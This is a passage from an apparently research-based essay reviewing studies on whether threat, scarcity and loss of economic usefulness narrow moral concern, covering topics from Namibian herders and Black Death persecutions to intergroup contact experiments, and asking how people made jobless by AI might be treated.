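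Colantone told Bocconi University that firms that adopt robots are successful and so, at least in principle, produce the money to pay for redistribution. The luxury-good hypothesis implies that the owners of these firms should find it easier to be inclusive as they grow richer and safer, but these studies don't test whether they do.

The studies suggest that people who lose their work may not unite against those who gain. Trade shocks in the United States pushed white and minority areas further apart, and those in Europe helped parties that blame foreigners. If AI made most people's labor unnecessary, those who lost their jobs might direct much of their anger at one another, especially if people in power encouraged it.

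The Edwardian example is more hopeful, but many of the Britons who changed their minds about the poor could imagine losing their own jobs, while people who own machines that do everyone's work would not face that risk.

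## Experiments on whether threat narrows moral concern

People can dislike a group and still think its members have rights. A nurse might detest a patient's politics but take as much care over his medicine as anyone else's. Someone else might have nothing against the people of a distant country and not care whether they have clean water. The nurse would score higher on a prejudice scale, so such scales can't show whether threat makes people stop caring what happens to outsiders. Researchers have to ask people directly who deserves moral concern, or measure what they will give up to help or harm someone.

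In Böhm and colleagues' formula, α is the weight a person puts on a fellow group member's payoff, and γ is the weight on an outsider's. Threat could shrink concern by lowering both weights, expand it by raising both, or shift it toward the person's own group by widening the gap between α and γ, either by raising α or by lowering γ.

### Scoring a moral circle

*Moral expansiveness* (Crimston, Bain and colleagues, 2016) introduced a scale that measures the size of a person's moral circle. Participants place 30 entities, such as a close friend, a dolphin and a coral reef, in one of four zones. Entities in the inner circle, whose welfare the participant feels personally obliged to protect, score 3 points. Those in the outer circle, toward whom the obligation is much weaker, score 2. Those in the fringes, toward whom there is no obligation, score 1, and those outside the boundary score 0. Totals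 run from 0 to 90, and the first 117 Americans to complete the scale averaged 44.

This table shows invented scores for a woman before and after a frightening conflict with another group. Each category contains three entities, so it can add up to 9 points:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Family and friends | 9 | 9 |
| Her own group | 6 | 9 |
| Outgroups | 6 | 3 |
| Revered people | 6 | 6 |
| Stigmatized people | 6 | 6 |
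| Villains | 0 | 0 |
| Highly sentient animals | 6 | 6 |
| Less sentient animals | 3 | 3 |
| The environment | 3 | 3 |
| Plants | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 45 | 45 |

Her concern has shifted from outsiders to her own group, but her total is the same. Researchers who want to detect a shift therefore have to compare the categories. In a task from *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, participants divide 100 "moral units" among 16 circles, from their immediate family to everything in existence. Because the units always add up to 100, the task can reveal a shift but not growth or shrinkage in total concern.

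Participants give up nothing by placing a stranger in the inner circle, but their scores do seem to reflect real concern. Crimston and colleagues found that the scores predicted volunteering, and also willingness to die to save others, even after accounting for how warm participants thought the entities were. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) reports higher scores in two groups of unusually altruistic people than in a comparison group.

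### Moral circles in 36 countries

If inclusive morality depends on wealth and safety, people in rich and safe countries should have larger moral circles. In *Moral expansiveness around the world*, Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues (2023) preregistered their hypotheses and gave the Moral Expansiveness Scale to 6,665 university students in 36 countries. National income, prosperity, democracy, the homicide rate and a standard measure of economic inequality all failed to predict students' scores. Differences between countries accounted for only 4 percent of the variation in scores.

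Within countries, students who trusted other people more had slightly larger moral circles, and those who saw a wide gap between rich and poor had slightly smaller ones. Both estimates were below one point on the 90-point scale.

These results are weak evidence against the luxury-good hypothesis. A university student in Uganda may be much safer and better off than most Ugandans. Rich countries also tend to be prosperous and democratic, and the researchers put all these factors into the same model, which makes it hard to detect the effect of any one of them. They analyzed only total scores, so they would have missed a shift like the one in the table. Having a larger moral circle may also lead people to trust others more, rather than the reverse. Kirkland and colleagues call for experiments that change how unequal a society seems and then measure moral expansiveness.

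### Paying to harm a stranger

Games played for money let researchers vary the threat itself. In a joy-of-destruction game, two anonymous players can each destroy some of the other's money but gain nothing by it. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments with this game and its variants, and cites a meta-analysis in which players chose to destroy money about 30 percent of the time.

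Simunovic and colleagues (2013) varied whether the other player could strike. About half of the participants struck first when both players could strike, but only 4 percent did when the other player was powerless. Abbink and de Haan (2014) used a longer game, in which a player could pay to wipe out the other's earnings and prevent retaliation. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players had this power and zero when only one did.

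Two teams found a very large effect of threat in different games. But a player who strikes out of fear may still think the other player matters, just as someone may regret having to injure an attacker. When Simunovic and colleagues also gave some participants a way to protect themselves, most of those who had previously chosen to strike used it instead, which suggests they had wanted to be safe more than to harm the other player.

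People sometimes harm others who pose no threat to them. Kessler and colleagues (2012) found that 15.5 percent of players destroyed the money of someone who could not retaliate. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) gave more than 400 Americans the chance to do this at no cost to themselves, and 11.5 percent did so when they knew nothing about the other person. Destruction rose among both Democrats and Republicans when they learned the other person's political affiliation, although that person still could not retaliate.

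Competition can also make people more destructive. Jauernig and colleagues (2016) had participants compete before playing a game in which they could destroy other players' money. Winners destroyed more of the losers' money than other losers did, so winning did not make them more generous. After a follow-up experiment, researchers attributed the destruction to both spite and fear of being attacked.

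### Scarcity among Namibian herders

In *Resource Scarcity and Antisocial Behavior*, Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) had 120 herders in southern Namibia play the joy-of-destruction game. Half lived where the land produced at least 400 kilograms of plant matter per hectare, and half where it produced less than 100. The difference comes mainly from the soil, and people in both areas share a language, a religion and a way of life, so the herders' own behavior is unlikely to have caused the scarcity.

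Each herder received 10 Namibian dollars, about a quarter of a day's wage, and could pay 1 dollar to destroy 5 of another herder's. In the poorer area 40 percent did so, compared with 23 percent in the richer one. The researchers report a p-value of 0.04, using a test that considered only whether scarcity made people more destructive. A test that allowed for a difference in either direction would give about 0.08, so the simple comparison is only modest evidence. The difference remained after they controlled for herd size and for what each herder expected his partner to do. Saleh (2020) found a similar pattern among Syrian refugees, who were more destructive in camp districts with fewer facilities.

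Fear explains part of the destruction. Among herders who expected to lose money to their partner, 93 percent in the poorer area destroyed the partner's money, compared with 69 percent in the richer area. But scarcity seemed to matter even without that fear, because among herders who expected no such loss, 22 percent in the poorer area destroyed the partner's money, compared with 7 percent in the richer area.

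The victims were members of the herders' own communities, so the result doesn't show scarcity turning people away from outsiders and toward their own group. Scarcity also didn't make the herders less cooperative. *Resource Scarcity, Spite and Cooperation* (2013), an earlier version of the study, describes a second game in which the same herders could contribute to a common fund. Those in the poorer area gave an average of 4.73 dollars out of 10, and those in the richer area gave 4.45.

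Lohmann and colleagues (2023) found something similar when they surveyed Chinese students before and after the COVID-19 outbreak. Students with more exposure to the virus became more antisocial but no less willing to help. Harming and helping can change separately, so an increase in destructive behavior doesn't prove that people have stopped caring about others.

### War and generosity

People who have lived through war often become more generous, at least to their own group. In *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (2016), Bauer, Blattman and colleagues reanalyzed data from 16 studies of wartime violence. In games played for money, people with more exposure to violence treated members of their own group better by about 0.25 standard deviations, based on 12 estimates. Their treatment of outsiders differed by only 0.04 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. That figure comes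 from only four estimates, so the true difference could easily be moderate in either direction.

One of the studies took place in Sierra Leone eight years after the violence. Participants shared money with an anonymous person either from their own village or from a distant one. Direct victims of the war were less selfish toward fellow villagers by 23 percentage points, but no different toward people from the distant village. The effect was especially large among those who had been children or teenagers during the war. This age difference gives some support to the developmental reading of Buchanan and Powell's theory, though other studies found that violence changed adults too.

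Tajikistan was different because neighbors had fought each other in its civil war. People there who had experienced more violence trusted an anonymous fellow villager less, perhaps because he might have been on the other side. They evidently didn't consider someone an insider just for living in the same village.

Nobody randomly assigns people to suffer violence, and attackers may target families who were already active in their communities. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* (Kibris and Cesur, 2022) came closer to random assignment with a natural experiment among Turkish conscripts. Those exposed to armed conflict showed little sign of greater social or political participation, but they were more hostile to minorities and more opposed to resolving conflicts peacefully. These are attitudes rather than choices with something at stake, so they don't directly contradict the games.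 But Chuah and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in a game for money between Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia. Those who had experienced the long conflict in Aceh were more destructive, especially toward the other ethnic group.

These results may differ because people don't always connect outsiders with the violence. Ethnic divisions were not central to Sierra Leone's war, so victims had no particular reason to blame a stranger from a distant village. In Aceh, participants could connect the other group with the conflict. If this explanation is right, violence makes people kinder to their own side, and crueler to outsiders mainly when they associate those outsiders with the danger.

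### Giving during the pandemic

A virus threatens people without being part of a rival group. Fridman, Gershon and Gneezy (2022), in *Increased generosity under COVID-19 threat*, analyzed 696,942 donation records from before and during the pandemic, and ran a dictator game with 1,003 people over six months. In both, people gave more when the virus threatened their county, but a greater threat did not increase giving further.

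Brañas-Garza, Jorrat and colleagues (2022), in *Exposure to the COVID-19 pandemic environment and generosity*, found the opposite in Spain. They asked 969 people how much of a €100 prize they would donate to charity, and donations fell over six days of the first lockdown, particularly among older people. The study can't establish that the virus caused the decline, and it covered only six days. *Exploring the relationship between exposure to COVID-19 and donations* reports that research from other countries more often finds that exposure to the pandemic made people willing to give.

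Grimalda, Buchan and colleagues (2021) studied who benefits from such generosity in *Exposure to COVID-19 is associated with increased altruism*. They gave 932 Americans a $5 bonus and 723 Italians a €4 bonus. Participants could keep the money or donate some of it to one of three COVID-19 relief charities, which worked in their state or region, across their country, or around the world. Americans gave 21.5 percent of the available money to the local charity, 7.5 percent to the national one and 5.8 percent to the global one. Italians divided their donations more evenly, giving 18.6, 16.3 and 13.2 percent.

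The number of cases in a participant's county made no clear difference to donations. But people who had caught the virus, or knew someone who had, were more likely to donate (by 0.22 standard deviations) and gave more when they did (0.25). The pattern was similar in both countries, though weaker in Italy. The researchers preregistered the study but added this measure of personal exposure to their plan later, so the result needs confirmation.

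Across the two countries, personal exposure was associated with slightly more giving to local charities (0.11 standard deviations) and more giving to the global charity (0.16), although the global result narrowly missed statistical significance. These results show no sign that people helped their neighbors at the expense of foreigners. The researchers also randomly prompted some participants to think of the pandemic as a local, national or worldwide problem. This had little effect, except that Italians who read about a worldwide problem gave a little more to the global charity and less to the national one.

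All three charities addressed a danger that donors also faced. Foreigners with other problems may have received less help. Adena and Harke (2022), in *COVID-19 and pro-sociality*, note that the pandemic drew attention away from refugees and famine in poorer countries.

### Does concern shrink, shift or grow?

The evidence best supports a shift toward one's own group under threat. In the war studies, which measured the treatment of both insiders and outsiders, most of the change came from people treating insiders better. The Turkish and Indonesian results suggest that people also treat outsiders worse when they associate them with the enemy.

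There is less evidence that threat reduces moral concern in general. Scarcity made Namibian herders more willing to harm members of their own communities, but they cooperated as much as before. The pandemic studies provide some evidence that threat increases concern in general, though the effects were small and the donors were responding to a danger they shared with the recipients.

Outsiders can lose help even if people care about them as much as before. Suppose a woman gives away $1,000 a year, $600 to people in her town and $400 to people elsewhere. After a disaster, she decides her neighbors need $800. If she keeps to the same budget, people elsewhere get half as much, even though she cares about them no less. People whose labor nobody needed, and who lived on the generosity of the rich, could lose support in the same way during a crisis, even if nobody blamed them for it.

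## Exclusion of groups that are useless rather than dangerous

People can stop caring what happens to others for reasons other than fear. In *Moral exclusion and injustice*, the psychologist Susan Opotow (1990) describes how harming or exploiting people can seem acceptable to someone who has placed them outside the scope of justice, the boundary within which rules of fairness apply. In her account, either conflict or a lack of felt connection can lead to this exclusion. A soldier may stop asking what is fair to the enemy because they are at war, and a shopper may never ask whether the woman who sewed his shirt earned a fair wage because he feels no connection to her.

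*Distinguishing Two Meanings of Moral Exclusion* separates two senses of the term. A landlord who evicts a family because he thinks they deserve it still cares about justice, while one who evicts them without wondering whether it is fair does not apply justice to them at all. Two experiments produced evidence compatible with both meanings. Lima-Nunes, Pereira and Correia, in *Justice seems not to be for all*, add that someone who sees justice as irrelevant to a group may follow his own interests. He can then harm its members without having a grievance against them, and has no reason to help them unless he gains by it.

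They also describe a workplace study by Brockner in which employees cared less about whether layoffs followed a fair procedure when they were not close to the people laid off. Nothing suggests the employees disliked these people, so this looks like the favoritism without hostility that Brewer described.

Favoritism alone can leave outsiders who depend on others with nothing. Suppose a hospital has 80 beds for 100 equally sick patients, of whom 80 are locals and 20 are outsiders. If the doctors choose the local whenever they have to choose, no outsider gets a bed, just as if the doctors hated them.

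### A useful beetle and a harmful one

Opotow tested her ideas in 1993 by asking people about a beetle. According to Lima-Nunes and colleagues, participants read one of two versions of a textbook article. In one, the beetle killed pests and pollinated crops, which was worth $1 billion a year to humans. In the other, it destroyed crops and ate stored grain, costing humans $1 billion a year. The experiment also examined how similar to humans the beetle seemed and how badly humans needed its habitat.

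Participants were more willing to protect the useful beetle and more likely to think fairness applied to it. They included the beetle in their scope of justice only when it was doubtful that humans needed the habitat. Similarity made no difference by itself, but when there was little conflict, people who saw the beetle as similar to themselves were more likely to think fairness applied to it. Greater conflict therefore seems to have prevented any sense of connection from having this effect.

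However, the experiment didn't include a beetle that neither helped nor harmed humans. An insect that eats a billion dollars' worth of food is a threat, so we can't tell whether participants would also have abandoned one that was merely useless.

A follow-up study, *Predicting Protection* (Opotow, 1994), is more informative about why people protect what is useful. In it, 432 high school students allocated a resource to a beetle and answered questions about their scope of justice. Usefulness had a strong direct effect: students protected a useful beetle without first coming to believe that they owed it fairness. By contrast, students who saw the beetle as needy were more likely to include it in their scope of justice, and protected it partly for that reason.

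If people respond to each other as the students responded to the beetle, a group that others protect because it is useful may never have had much moral standing, and could lose that protection as soon as it stopped being useful. But losing their work would also make people needier, which might bring them inside the scope of justice. Responses to a beetle are weak evidence for how people would treat each other, because people often blame the poor for being needy but don't blame insects, and because the students gave up little by helping the beetle.

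### Persecution during the Black Death

Some historical cases are harder. The plague reached the Sicilian port of Messina in October 1347 and killed about 40 percent of Europe's people within five years. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. At the same time, many towns depended on Jewish moneylenders, because the Church restricted Christians' lending at interest.

Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2019), in *Negative shocks and mass persecutions*, studied 124 towns that had a Jewish community when the plague arrived and for which they could estimate how many people died. In 58 of these towns (47 percent), people killed or expelled Jews between 1347 and 1352. The researchers found that persecution was less likely where more people had died:

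probability of persecution = 0.831 − 0.009 × percentage of the town that died

A town where 20 percent of the people died had about a 65 percent chance of persecuting its Jews, compared with about 29 percent for a town where 60 percent died. In a more flexible curve, the probability rises to about 80 percent in towns where 16 percent died, then falls toward zero in the worst-hit towns.

This is surprising if people persecute those they blame, since more deaths should mean more blame. Jedwab and colleagues explain it with a model in which the majority persecutes a minority when its resentment of them outweighs their usefulness. Both can grow as the death toll rises. The plague wrecked trade and credit, so a surviving lender may have been more useful to a town that had lost half its people.

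These invented numbers show how the model works in a town that relies on Jewish lenders and in one where other people can lend:

| Share of town that dies | Resentment | Usefulness, if the town relies on Jewish lenders | Usefulness, if others can lend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 20% | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 60% | 16 | 20 | 5 |

One town relies on Jewish lenders and another does not. Neither persecutes its Jews before the plague. When a fifth of the people die, both do, because resentment of the Jews rises faster than their usefulness. When 60 percent die, only the town that relies on Jewish lenders protects them.

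In this model, a minority with no usefulness has nothing to offset even slight resentment. If nobody resents it, the majority has no reason to attack it or to feed it.

### Did the deaths make the difference?

Towns that lost more people might have differed in some other way that made them more tolerant. Jedwab and colleagues found that mortality was unrelated to a town's size, its access to markets or its record of persecution before the plague. They also used two instruments, which are factors that should have affected persecution only by changing how many people died. The instruments were how early the plague reached a town and how good its trade links to Messina were, holding its overall trade links constant. Because the plague was deadliest early on, towns that it reached sooner or that had better links to Messina tended to lose more people.

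In the basic comparison, an extra 10 percentage points of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 9 points. The estimate was 16 points with the instrument based on links to Messina and 28 points with the one based on timing.

The timing instrument has a weakness because towns that the plague reached later had fewer deaths but also more time to hear the rumor that Jews had poisoned wells, which could itself have led to more persecution. The rumor spread from Chillon Castle, in what is now Switzerland, where Jews confessed under torture in September 1348. Controlling for timing and for distance from places linked to the rumor lowers the basic estimate from 9 points to between 5 and 7, so the rumor may explain part of the pattern, but probably not all of it.

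Jedwab and colleagues found the same pattern when they left out towns that had lost at least half their people, and they argue that a mob with axes and pitchforks needed little organization. Both points count against the explanation that survivors in the worst-hit towns were too few or too sick to organize a massacre. Another possible explanation is that people stopped blaming the Jews once they saw Jews dying too. This is weakened by the fact that 42 of the 58 persecutions came after Pope Clement VI gave those deaths as a reason not to blame the Jews, in September 1348.

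The fourteenth-century data are rough. Where a source said only that mortality was "high", the researchers counted it as 50 percent. They know the size of the Jewish community in only 30 of the towns, and nobody recorded how much each town resented its Jews or gained from their work. The researchers have to infer resentment and usefulness from proxies such as a town's distance to Chillon and whether its Jews lent money.

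### Useful to whom?

These indirect measures give the model some support. Where Jews lent money, an extra 10 percentage points of mortality lowered the chance of persecution by 14 points, compared with 6 points elsewhere. Higher mortality also lowered the chance of persecution more in large towns, in towns with the best access to markets and in towns where medieval trade routes crossed. It did not lower it in the towns nearest Chillon or in those nearest the Rhine, along which the rumor traveled, but each of those groups contained only about a dozen towns.

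But the estimates from Jedwab and colleagues also imply that towns with Jewish lenders were more likely to persecute Jews at most levels of mortality. The difference in probability is

0.60 − 0.008 × percentage of the town that died

At the average mortality of 39 percent, a town where Jews lent money was about 29 percentage points more likely to persecute them than a town where they did not. The difference disappears only when three-quarters of the town dies. Lending made Jews more useful as the crisis deepened, but it also seems to have made them more hated from the start. Debtors had a motive to kill lenders, since doing so could cancel their debts.

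The evidence that Jews were less protected where others could replace them is also weak. The researchers report that higher mortality did not protect Jews near Florence, Venice and other financial centers, where Christians could lend instead. However, their figures suggest that almost no towns near these centers persecuted Jews at any level of mortality, so there was little persecution for higher mortality to prevent.

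Townspeople could also disagree about who was useful. In Strasbourg, the city council wanted to protect the Jews, whose lending and trade mattered to the local economy, but guild members saw them as competitors. When opponents overthrew the council, one of the new government's first acts was to destroy the Jewish community. So to stay safe, a minority may need to be useful to whoever is in power, even after power changes hands.

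The plague also offers a little evidence about people with little economic value. In Narbonne, in southern France, beggars were rumored to have poisoned the wells, and people persecuted them. Jedwab and colleagues say that Jews were the only other minority persecuted in this period. Other towns had beggars and apparently left them alone. Being of no use seems to have made people easy to attack once someone blamed them, but it doesn't seem to have been the reason for attacking them.

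### When others learn to do the same work

Saumitra Jha's research on Indian ports does not show what happens to a minority that loses its usefulness altogether. The Reformation is a closer case, because it ended an advantage that German Jews had held for centuries.

Before 1517, the Catholic ban on lending at interest kept most Christians out of moneylending, and Jews were also more likely to be able to read and do arithmetic. Protestants then allowed or tolerated lending at interest, and Martin Luther urged his followers to educate their children. Christians in Protestant areas could now do work that had been left largely to Jews, while the ban remained in Catholic areas.

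Becker and Pascali (2019), in *Religion, Division of Labor, and Conflict*, found that persecution of Jews and anti-Jewish publishing became more common in Protestant areas relative to Catholic ones, especially in cities where Jews were already established as moneylenders. According to a Barcelona School of Economics summary, *Economic incentives and the geography of anti-Semitism*, the main analysis covered 1,298 cities from 1300 to 1700. In the century of the Reformation, pogroms increased in cities that became Protestant, four times as much in trading cities as in others. In Catholic cities, pogroms declined by similar amounts in trading cities and others.

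Comparing with Catholic cities controls for changes that affected all of Germany, and comparing with nontrading cities controls for changes that affected all Protestants equally. The second comparison matters because Luther wrote a book urging rulers to burn synagogues and expel the Jews. His hatred could have made every Protestant city more hostile, but it doesn't easily explain why hostility grew most where Jews had been lenders. It may explain some of this, since Luther also attacked Jewish moneylending, and Becker and Pascali acknowledge that his readers may have directed their anger at cities with Jewish lenders.

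They also checked whether Jews had lost their position. In an 1882 census of Prussia, Jews had a smaller share of banking and finance in Protestant areas than in Catholic ones. Anti-Semitic parties won more votes in the Protestant areas in the 1890s.

### Lost usefulness or new competition?

Because of the Reformation, Protestants no longer needed Jewish lenders, and Protestants who became lenders had Jewish rivals. Either change could have led to persecution. In the blame-and-usefulness model, suppose a city's resentment of its Jews is 8 and their usefulness is 10. The city will turn on them if their usefulness falls to 6 or if competition raises resentment to 12.

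Becker and Pascali favor competition as the explanation. The Indian ports fit this reading, because Muslims there lost their advantage in shipping to Europeans, and their Hindu neighbors did not become rivals. In Germany, the Jews' neighbors copied their advantage and became their rivals. Still, Germany and India are too different for this comparison to settle the matter.

The distinction matters for people whose labor nobody needs. If competition led to persecution in Germany, they might escape it, because they would not be competing for customers with the people who owned the machines. But if Jews had always been in danger and only their usefulness had protected them, people with no work would lose a similar protection. Even then, they would be attacked only if someone had a motive, such as a rumor or something worth taking.

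German Jews were also never useless. After the Reformation they had become replaceable, but they still lent money, traded and paid taxes. Jedwab and colleagues report that towns that had massacred their Jews during the Black Death grew more slowly in later centuries, which suggests, but can't prove, that the towns had lost something valuable. These studies therefore show how usefulness can protect a group that others already resent, but they are much weaker evidence about a group that has nothing to offer and that nobody resents.

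### When killing costs the killers little

People who don't work still use land, water and public money. *Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models when a group in power would gain by killing another group. It predicts that mass killing is most likely in countries that are polarized, earn a lot from natural resources and have low labor productivity. Oil income continues after a massacre because it doesn't depend on the victims' labor, as factory output does.

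A simplified version of the calculation is

gain from killing = victims' share of resource income − lost output − cost of the violence

Suppose a minority receives $2 billion a year of a country's oil income, and the rulers make $3 billion a year from its work through taxes and profits. Killing its members would cost the rulers $1 billion a year, plus the cost of the violence. If the rulers made only $0.2 billion a year from the minority's work, killing its members would gain them $1.8 billion a year, minus the cost of the violence.

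The model also predicts more killing where institutions limit how unequally rulers can divide the income, because rulers who can stop paying a minority have less reason to kill it. This complicates Sauer's proposal to protect people through well-designed rules. A legal right to a share of the country's wealth could make its holders a target if the law prevented rulers from cutting off the money but was too weak to prevent a massacre.

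Esteban and colleagues tested the model on data on countries and ethnic groups, and report that the results confirm the role of oil, gas, diamonds and the other main factors. But countries with low productivity also tend to have weak courts and frequent civil wars. Low productivity across a country also does not mean that its rulers have no use for a particular group.

The calculation also assumes that the rulers' γ (the weight they put on an outsider's payoff) is zero. Such rulers would leave outsiders alone if they had nothing to gain by killing them. But they can commit mass killing without hatred if the victims have something the rulers want. Even a small positive γ might prevent this, because the victims lose their lives and the rulers gain only money.

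### Who keeps unneeded people alive?

Governments can also let people die without attacking them. The anthropologist Tania Li considers this in *To Make Live or Let Die* (2009), about rural people in Asia who have lost their land. Li argues that there are too few factory jobs for them, although economists have often assumed that people who leave farming will find factory work. She also argues that it is implausible to call them a reserve of labor that employers will need later. Employers do not need their labor, and governments have cut programs that once supported them.

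Li did her own fieldwork in Indonesia. In *Surplus Populations*, she writes that highlanders pushed off their land on the island of Sulawesi gain nothing when manufacturing jobs appear in China. The world economy may need more workers overall and still have no use for these highlanders. She criticizes the World Bank's 2008 report on agriculture for its faith that every country would eventually move from farming to manufacturing.

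Li then asks who would act to keep such people alive, and why. She contrasts India, where a program to keep people alive took shape around a "right to food", with Indonesia, where the 1965 massacre of the organized left had made dispossessed people badly exposed. Employers had little need for the rural poor in either country, so their usefulness as workers can't explain the difference. The contrast suggests that protection depends on whether anyone organizes to demand it.

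The Indonesian case also connects the exclusion of groups seen as dangerous with the exclusion of groups seen as useless. The army and its allies killed leftists because they saw them as a threat. Decades later, rural people who threatened nobody had fewer organizations to represent them. When a government destroys a movement it fears, it may also remove the main protection for people it doesn't fear but would neglect.

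A comparison of two countries can't show how much this mattered. India held competitive elections for nearly all of this period, so politicians who ignored hungry voters could lose office, while Indonesia was a dictatorship from the 1960s until 1998. But elections and organizations can both give people influence over a government that has no use for their work.

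## Contact, distance and the separation of the rich

Opotow counted a lack of felt connection among the causes of moral exclusion. Meeting people is one way to form a connection, and in 1954 Gordon Allport argued that it reduces prejudice under the right conditions. Psychologists call this the contact hypothesis.

Allport named four conditions: equal status, common goals, cooperation, and support from authorities, law or custom. Parents from two neighborhoods who rebuild a playground together might meet all four if none of them is in charge of the others, they all want the playground finished, nobody can lift the beams alone, and the town council backs the project. The Robbers Cave experiment fits this view, since the boys stayed hostile when they only ate together but made friends when they had to work together.

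### Does contact reduce prejudice?

*A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies and found that contact typically reduced prejudice, even toward members of the other group whom participants had never met. Contact also reduced prejudice when Allport's conditions were missing.

But only 5 percent of these studies were experiments, as Paluck, Green and Green (2019) point out in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*. Most were surveys, which can mislead because tolerant people seek out contact. A man who dislikes immigrants may avoid the café where they gather, so its customers will be less prejudiced than he is even if going there changes nobody.

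Paluck, Green and Green therefore kept only experiments that assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Across the 27 they found, contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations, but by only 0.25 for prejudice against ethnic, racial and religious groups and immigrants. None of the experiments on race or ethnicity included anyone over 25. Larger experiments tended to find smaller effects, which suggests that small studies that found little effect went unpublished. In the three experiments with an analysis plan set in advance, the average reduction was only 0.016 standard deviations.

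Matt Lowe's *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (2025) reviewed 41 preregistered experiments with 39,623 participants. Contact improved attitudes and behavior by an average of 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people who give a tolerant answer from 50 to 54 percent. Face-to-face programs that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better. Clochard's *Reducing Prejudice* reports a larger average of about 0.3 standard deviations from 61 papers but also finds signs of publication problems, so Lowe's figure is probably a better guide to what a new program would achieve.

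Long contact doesn't guarantee a large effect either. Lowe describes an experiment that randomly assigned seats to more than 2,000 pupils in Hungarian schools. The pupils spent several hundred hours beside a classmate, but this had no detectable effect on ethnic discrimination or friendships. In Afghanistan, Zhou and Lyall (2025) gave locals and migrants more than 300 hours of job training together. Eight months later, the locals' attitudes and behavior toward migrants had not changed.

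### Friends, but not their group

Contact often improves relations between the people who meet. *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq* (Mousa, 2020) reports an experiment with Christian amateur players who had fled the Islamic State. Many of them suspected their Muslim neighbors of helping it. Each team was randomly assigned three extra players, either all Muslims or all fellow Christians, for a two-month league.

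Six months after the league ended, Christians who had played with Muslims were 49 percentage points more likely to train with Muslims regularly. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim on another team to win a sportsmanship prize, and 13 points more likely to accept a mixed team the next season. But they were not detectably more likely to use a restaurant voucher in mostly Muslim Mosul or to attend a mixed social event. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbors, though they agreed more that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions were arbitrary.

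Lowe found something similar in an earlier experiment that randomly assigned Indian men to cricket teams and opponents. Men whose teammates came from other castes later chose about 50 percent more players from other castes for a future match. Playing against other castes seemed to make relations worse, though the estimate was imprecise. Paying players for their individual performance, which gave teammates a reason to compete with each other, did not undo the benefit of playing together. Some men also befriended and traded with other-caste players from outside their team, but these effects were weaker and didn't extend beyond the village.

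In Böhm and colleagues' formula, contact of this kind seems to move a few outsiders into the group whose payoffs a person weights by α, while leaving γ, the weight on all other outsiders, about the same. In a large population, this would help only a small share of outsiders. Suppose 1,000 rich people live among a million poor people, and each rich person knows 20 poor people well. If the rich help only the poor people they know, at least 98 percent of the poor get no help from them.

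### Rich and poor pupils in Delhi

Only 5 percent of the experiments in Lowe's review concern social class. The best evidence on class comes from a change in the law in Delhi. The city's elite private schools charge at least 2,000 rupees a month, about a quarter of what the median household spent in 2010, and used to teach only children from wealthy families. The state had leased most of them their land cheaply on condition that they also serve the poor, but for decades nobody enforced this. In 2007, after a court prompted it to act, the government ordered these schools to give 20 percent of new places free to children from households earning less than about $2,000 a year. The schools had to teach these children in the same classrooms as everyone else.

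The order applied only to new pupils, and a few schools were exempt, so Rao (2019), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, could compare the gap between younger and older pupils in the two kinds of school. As an invented example, suppose that 35 percent of younger pupils and 25 percent of older ones volunteer for charity in a school that has to admit the poor, while in an exempt school the figures are 22 and 25 percent. The younger pupils' rate is 10 points higher than the older pupils' in the first school and 3 points lower in the second, so the estimated effect of poor classmates is 13 points. Rao's actual estimate was also 13 points, compared with a base of 24 percent.

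Rich pupils with poor classmates also shared 44 percent more money with an anonymous poor child at another school. They gave 24 percent more to anonymous rich children too, often by splitting the money equally. So they seem to have become fairer in general, as well as kinder to the poor.

To measure discrimination, Rao had rich pupils choose teammates for a relay race after watching everyone sprint. They could pick a faster poor child or a slower rich one. Only 6 percent picked the slower rich child when the prize was 500 rupees, about a month's pocket money for the older pupils, but almost a third did when it was 50 rupees. Having had poor classmates reduced this discrimination by 12 percentage points. Rao estimates that rich pupils without poor classmates would give up an average of 35 rupees to avoid a poor teammate, while those with poor classmates would give up less than 3.

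Some schools assigned study partners by the alphabetical order of first names, so chance determined which rich pupils worked with a poor one. This helps separate the effect of contact from the influence of teachers, who might have talked more about fairness once poor children arrived. Having a poor study partner accounted for 70 percent of the increase in rich pupils' willingness to spend an afternoon playing with poor children and 38 percent of the increase in their generosity toward the poor. Because this comparison is within classrooms, it is also less worrying that the study covered only 17 schools.

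Contact lowered the rich pupils' English scores by about 0.17 standard deviations and led more of them to swear, but it did not change their Hindi or mathematics scores or make them more disruptive.

Unlike the Iraqi footballers, these children treated strangers better. They had spent years with their poor classmates, starting in preschool, whereas the footballers were adults in a two-month league after a war. The difference would make sense if childhood shapes how people regard outsiders, as the developmental reading of Buchanan and Powell's theory implies, but Rao didn't compare children with adults. He also couldn't follow the pupils into adulthood to see whether they voted, hired or married differently.

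The proportion of each group matters too. In Delhi the poor were a fifth of the new intake. If most people had no work and a few were very rich, a school that reflected the population would have hardly any rich children. Lowe describes an Indian youth camp where Hindu boys on teams that were half Muslim became less willing to play with an unfamiliar Muslim than those on teams that were one-fifth Muslim. Attending the camp still improved relations overall.

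### A poor man on a rich street

Seeing poor people without getting to know them may have the opposite effect. In *Exposure to inequality affects support for redistribution*, Sands (2017) had actors stand in affluent shopping areas around Boston. Each actor sometimes wore shabby clothes to look poor and at other times dressed well and looked as if he was waiting for a friend. He never begged or spoke to anyone. Just beyond him, a petitioner asked passersby to support either a higher tax on incomes above $1 million or a reduction in plastic bags.

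When the actor was white, 14 percent of the people approached signed the tax petition if he looked affluent and 6 percent if he looked poor. When he was Black, looking poor made no clear difference. The plastic bag petition did not get fewer signatures when a poor-looking man stood nearby, so the drop in signatures for the tax petition wasn't simply due to people hurrying past him.

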